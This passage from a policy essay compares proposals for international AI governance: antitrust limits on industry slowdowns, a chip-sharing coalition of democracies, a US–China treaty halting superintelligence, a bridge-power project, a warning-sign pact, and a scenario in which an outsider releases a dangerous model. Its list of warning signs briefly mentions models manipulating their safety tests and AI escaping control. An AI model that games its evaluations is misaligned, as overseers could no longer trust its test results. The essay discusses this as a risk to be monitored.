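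Rivals can still usually share information about security flaws, help write open technical standards and pay for common safety tests. They may also lobby together for a law that binds them all. A company is free to slow down alone, as Anthropic did, and others may independently decide to follow. But each then has to guess whether the rest will do the same, and an agreement is supposed to remove that uncertainty.

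A president's approval does not solve the antitrust problem. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices. The companies claimed that federal officials had encouraged them, but the Court held that officials' tacit approval gave them no immunity. The six companies in the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards. If they used those meetings to agree on release dates, Trump's signature would probably not protect them. The same applies to an agreement that Nvidia would refuse chips to developers outside the accord, which a court might well treat as an illegal boycott.

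The simplest way for the government to help is to impose the limit itself, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Congress could instead exempt a particular kind of agreement from competition law. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to challenge it, although private parties could still sue.

Another route, which needs no new legislation, is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defence, and it gives companies that follow an approved agreement a legal defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let suppliers coordinate deliveries of medical equipment during the pandemic. Whether slowing down AI would count as national defence is an open question, especially under an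 administration that sees American speed in AI as a form of security.

Any of these exemptions could protect an ordinary cartel. The largest developers would gain if a shared limit on the pace of development kept smaller rivals from catching up, and they could hide a commercial bargain behind technical language about safety. The 1950 law partly guards against this. The attorney general must approve the agreement after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, officials monitor how the companies carry it out, and the agreement expires unless the government renews it.

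## Proposals for an AI coalition that does not include everyone

Even an agreement that American law allowed would not bind a developer in Shanghai or Abu Dhabi. Only governments can constrain those developers, and several people have drafted plans for some governments to start cooperating without the rest.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share AI chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, could kill everyone.

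Two other plans are less drastic. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the University of Oxford, calls for mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) suggests a pact in which rivals agree in advance which warning signs should make them slow down.

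| | Coalition of democracies | US–China halt | Bridge-power project | Warning-sign pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Like-minded democracies | United States and China | Mid-sized economies with AI talent and computing | United States and China, with a wider group such as the G20 |
| Entry terms | Meet common standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression | Accept training limits, chip tracking and inspectors | Contribute money, computing, data or staff | Accept the warning signs and the brakes |
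| Outsiders | No chips until they join | No chips, then sanctions, then "other means" | No penalty | Rising costs and less market access |
| Verification | Safety tests under each member's law | Chip tracking, inspections and intelligence | No system for checking outsiders | Enough to make cheating risky, by methods still open |
| Who decides | Each government for itself | A council on which both founders have a veto | Managers whom member states appoint and oversee | Expert panels judge compliance, other powers unsettled |

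### Democracies that share chips

Amodei assumes that AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He writes that a country three years ahead of another in AI could be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. He also thinks AI could make repression permanent, so he wants a coalition of democracies to hold the lead. He thinks they can because they control the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. Members would also coordinate their safety tests, defend one another and share the economic gains. These benefits would draw in more countries until, ideally, all had joined.

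The argument depends most on the premise about chips. If an outsider can build a dangerous model anyway, the coalition has lost a chance to influence that outsider and gained little in return. Despite the American controls, Chinese developers are only months behind, much less than the three years in Amodei's comparison. He wants governments to tighten the controls and coordinate them with allies, which might lengthen the lead.

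Another problem is that the coalition would probably recruit undecided countries but not China, whose developers worry the members most. A government would have to reject AI-powered repression to join. Some governments that want chips might accept that, but the Chinese Communist Party probably would not, because it relies on censorship and surveillance to stay in power. Nordhaus's climate club failed for a similar reason when its carbon price was high.

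Excluding China might also make it race harder. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that before talks between the two governments in September 2026, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety negotiations could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Amodei's aim to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments would confirm that suspicion. A government that expects containment has good reason to hide its progress, build its own chips and refuse inspectors.

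However, most of the race would go on without the coalition. Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to grow by 48% in 2025, to $98 billion. American companies, which faced no embargo, expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Thorbecke thinks Silicon Valley's companies face the fiercest pressure from one another. Trump told reporters in July 2026 that "America's goal must be to dominate the future", according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's article *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

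Four years of chip controls have not ended contact between the US and China. Official talks on AI safety had stopped for two years, but AI was a major topic during Xi's three-day visit to the White House in September, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Excluding China from a coalition probably does little to speed it up, because it was already racing. Exclusion may do more harm later, since Amodei also hopes for an eventual agreement with authoritarian states, which would require China to let somebody check what its developers were doing.

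### A halt led by two rivals

Scher and colleagues want to stop the race, not win it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI reliably pursue what people want, and failure could mean human extinction. Even a 10% chance of that is unacceptable.
2. One such system, built anywhere, would threaten everyone.
3. A halt must therefore cover every country. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.
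4. Once convinced of the danger, the United States and China could bring in nearly every other country and stop the few that refused.
5. Inspectors could verify the halt, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and relatively few people have the skills.

The draft treaty bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers must disclose all their code and data. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running continuously at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could make little progress with a small hidden cluster.

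The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that this is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fit under the treaty's limit in about four years.

The fourth step matters most because it assumes that both governments will come to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. Chatham House thinks the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, access that the draft treaty requires.

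The United States and China could also each block inspections of their own sites. If somebody reports a secret project, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council, but the council decides by consensus and these two countries are its only initial members. If one vetoed an inspection, the other would have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers, which might well reveal cheating but would not give inspectors access to the site.

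### What the halt would do to states that refuse

Members would offer a reluctant state benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If it still refused, they would deny it AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If it worked towards superintelligence anyway, they could impose sanctions and visa bans, and then turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. That phrase is broad enough to cover sabotage or a military attack. Every member would have to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them.

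The treaty presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without approval is trying to build superintelligence, so a state that never signed could be punished for breaking a rule it had not accepted. Scher and colleagues defend this by comparing a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons. Tolerating a holdout would be reckless if they are right about the danger, but if they are wrong, two superpowers might attack a country for training something harmless, such as a large translation model.

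### Frontier models for the countries in between

Abecassis and colleagues call countries "AI bridge powers" if they have researchers, data and computing facilities but cannot stay at the frontier alone. If such a country buys American or Chinese AI, it depends on a seller who might copy its data, worsen the terms or cut it off. If it limits its use of foreign AI instead, it falls behind in wealth and military strength. Since none of these countries can afford a frontier programme alone, Abecassis and colleagues conclude that they should pool their resources, as European countries did to create the aircraft maker Airbus. Countries could join as full members or as research partners.

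Coalition members that depend on American AI risk losing access to it. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that many members of Pax Silica have sought reassurance that they will keep their access since an American order led Anthropic to suspend its two strongest models.

The plan depends mostly on the bridge powers catching up, which is less certain. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips, almost 14 times as much as the rest of the G7 combined. Abecassis and colleagues value EU commitments to new computing facilities at more than €20 billion, but they project that a single leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. The facilities would run on American chips, so the US government could stop the project by refusing export licences.

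The plan looks stronger on talent. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people who have moved to America, and the project would have to persuade them to leave. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got fairly close to the frontier with much less money than the leaders. They add that even a project that fell short would train people and build useful infrastructure.

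This is mainly a plan for sovereignty, with a more modest claim about safety. Abecassis and colleagues hope a responsible public project would attract scarce researchers, so that other developers would have to behave better to compete for them. Amodei makes a similar claim about Anthropic.

By itself, one more frontier developer adds one more chance of an accident, a theft or a reckless release. In the earlier example, ten actors each had a 5% chance of causing harm. An eleventh with the same chance would raise the total risk from 40% to 43%. To cancel out that increase, the newcomer's good example would have to reduce each of the others' chances from 5% to about 4.5%. A careful newcomer with only a 1% chance would need to reduce them to 4.9%.

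A careful project could therefore reduce the total risk even if it had only a little influence on its rivals, but there is little evidence that it would have any. It would also face pressure to hurry, because its members would be spending billions to catch up. A frontier model of their own would give the bridge powers more influence in negotiations over AI limits, but those limits would then need one more party's consent.

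### Brakes that do not need trust

Wagman, who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, takes the lack of trust between the United States and China as her starting point. Each will hold back only if it is confident that the other is holding back too. They are unlikely to agree soon on censorship, privacy or military AI, but neither would gain from AI that escapes control or helps somebody make a biological weapon. She therefore wants them to agree on early warning signs, any of which could require specified work to slow or pause:

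- AI does a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself.
- Models make increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate their safety tests.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
- A developer's use of computing power rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that make it much harder for people to see what their systems are doing.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also calls for early-warning thresholds, set below the "red lines" that no system should cross. Existing rules suggest that governments share some of these fears. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that New York requires serious AI incidents to be reported within about 72 hours, and that Chinese frameworks also require rapid reports.

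Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, so her plan depends on members catching cheats often enough to deter cheating. Suppose a government values a secret lead at 10 and the harm from exposure at 30. Any chance of detection above one in three would then deter it. If it values the lead at 60 instead, even certain detection would not be enough. Chatham House describes the United States and China as racing for an advantage that no rival could match, and a government that believes such an advantage is possible will value the lead very highly.

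Some of the most useful warning signs are the hardest to check from outside. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but only someone inside the company can tell how much of its research is done by AI. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators could help, but China would have to admit them, and each government would have to believe what the other's evaluators reported.

Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, would model penalties on those of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist funding. She prefers this model to nuclear arms control because private companies, not states, develop most advanced AI. Independent panels would judge companies and governments by results. Those that met the standards would gain market access, and the rest would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between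 the United States and China essential, but she wants a broader group such as the G20 to apply pressure.

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. In 2000 it began naming countries that did not cooperate, which made foreign banks wary of doing business in them, and more than 200 countries and territories now commit to its standards. The method suits banking because banks depend on one another. It would work on an AI company that sells to foreign customers, but not on one that gives its model away.

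### The case for including everyone

Amodei's essay soon drew a reply from the Toda Peace Institute, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). Ryan points out that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders. Many developing countries have weak defences against cyberattacks and hospitals that could not cope with a surge of patients, so they could suffer badly from a failure in a technology they had no part in governing. Ryan also argues that a closed coalition cannot easily see what is happening in the countries it excludes, and that governments are less likely to obey rules they did not help to write.

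Ryan holds up the NPT and the IAEA as the better model, because they include rivals as well as friends. He proposes four steps:

1. The UN General Assembly starts a process on how to verify what frontier developers do.
2. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks take a central part in setting the standards for tests and reports.
3. Experts design inspections using the lessons of arms control.
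4. A body that no single coalition controls gains authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

Ryan concedes that verification is hard. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. He thinks this is a reason to begin early.

Some developers also say they want such a body. Sam Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world urgently needs something like the IAEA for AI, according to Just Security.

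Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI. In a framework convention, states first agree on general aims and procedures, then negotiate the demanding obligations separately. This approach worked well for the ozone layer, where governments adopted a framework in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later, but less well for the climate, where the 1992 framework led to a Kyoto Protocol without the United States.

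So far the UN has mostly provided a place to talk. It held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, as could companies, researchers and campaigners. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity as their top priority, while most other groups put safety first. A UN panel of 40 experts presented a report on the science but made no policy recommendations, because its chairs thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

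Finlay (2026) says in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

The American government rejects global governance of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The lower-level adviser sent by the United States to the Geneva dialogue spoke about adoption and economic growth.

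China presents itself as the champion of open cooperation, and its own AI organisation admits any state. But some participants in a discussion held by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than commitments. If Chatham House is right about China's objection to inspections, China might dislike a universal body with real powers as much as the United States would. Chatham House adds that consensus at the UN tends to weaken a text, and that serious governance of AI may come only after a crisis.

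### Starting small and widening later

In Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House calls global consensus a "no-go" in the current political climate, but thinks smaller groups can agree on priority issues and then use multilateral bodies to spread what works. Scher and colleagues also propose proceeding in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

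Ryan's own example, the NPT, supports her. The United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, submitted identical drafts in 1967. Other states then negotiated changes, and nearly every state has now joined. The Financial Action Task Force also started small, with a few rich countries.

However, founders tend to write terms that suit themselves, and latecomers have to accept them, as buyers of nuclear equipment have found. Adding members later therefore does not fully answer Ryan's complaint about legitimacy. A small group could partly address it by giving the most exposed countries a say in the safety tests from the start, without giving each a veto.

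Eileen Donahoe argued in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* that smaller states can shape AI safety by pooling resources and using the influence of their markets.

### A dangerous model from outside

Suppose a company in a prosperous country that has joined none of these arrangements announces a new model. The company already owns all the chips it needs. Testers in member countries try a preview and find that the model gives detailed help with making a dangerous virus, so it fails their safety tests. The company plans to start selling online access the next day and to publish the weights in six weeks.

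| | First week | First month | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Governments with the legal power ban the model at home and stop chip exports | Members coordinate their bans and offer chips if the country adopts their tests | The chip ban begins to hold back the company's next model |
| US–China halt | The council demands information and members block chip supplies | Members impose sanctions and visa bans | Members may turn to "other means" |
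| Bridge-power project | Its scientists study the model and suggest defences | It invites the country or its researchers to take part | Its own model, if ready, gives customers an alternative |
| Warning-sign pact | Members compare the test results with the agreed warning signs | An expert panel judges the company and its government | Members restrict market access and raise the costs |

In the first week, members can do little except use their existing legal powers. Under the kind of testing law Amodei wants, a democracy could ban the model in its own market. But he would let each government decide for itself, so the model would stay on sale in some member countries until the last one acted, and in non-member countries even after that.

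The US–China halt would give members the strongest tools. Because they track chips, they might have found the project before the announcement. The 24-hour inspection rule would not bind the company's country, but few companies or governments could withstand losing access to both the American and Chinese economies. This design therefore has the best chance of preventing the release of the weights if both founders agree. However, either founder may use its veto if the company's country is a close ally.

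Wagman's pact would need a much faster procedure than that of the Financial Action Task Force, which inspired it. The task force normally gives a government about a year to fix serious problems before putting it on a public list, and by then the weights would have been online for more than ten months. The pact is also meant to slow its members, but if an outsider takes the lead, they may be tempted to release their own models sooner.

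The bridge-power project cannot compel the company to do anything, but its scientists could still be useful if the company publishes the weights. No government could recall the copies, and sanctions would come too late to keep dangerous people from getting the model. Members of any coalition would therefore have to spend the rest of the year on defence, by checking DNA orders more strictly, watching for unusual outbreaks and preparing vaccines.
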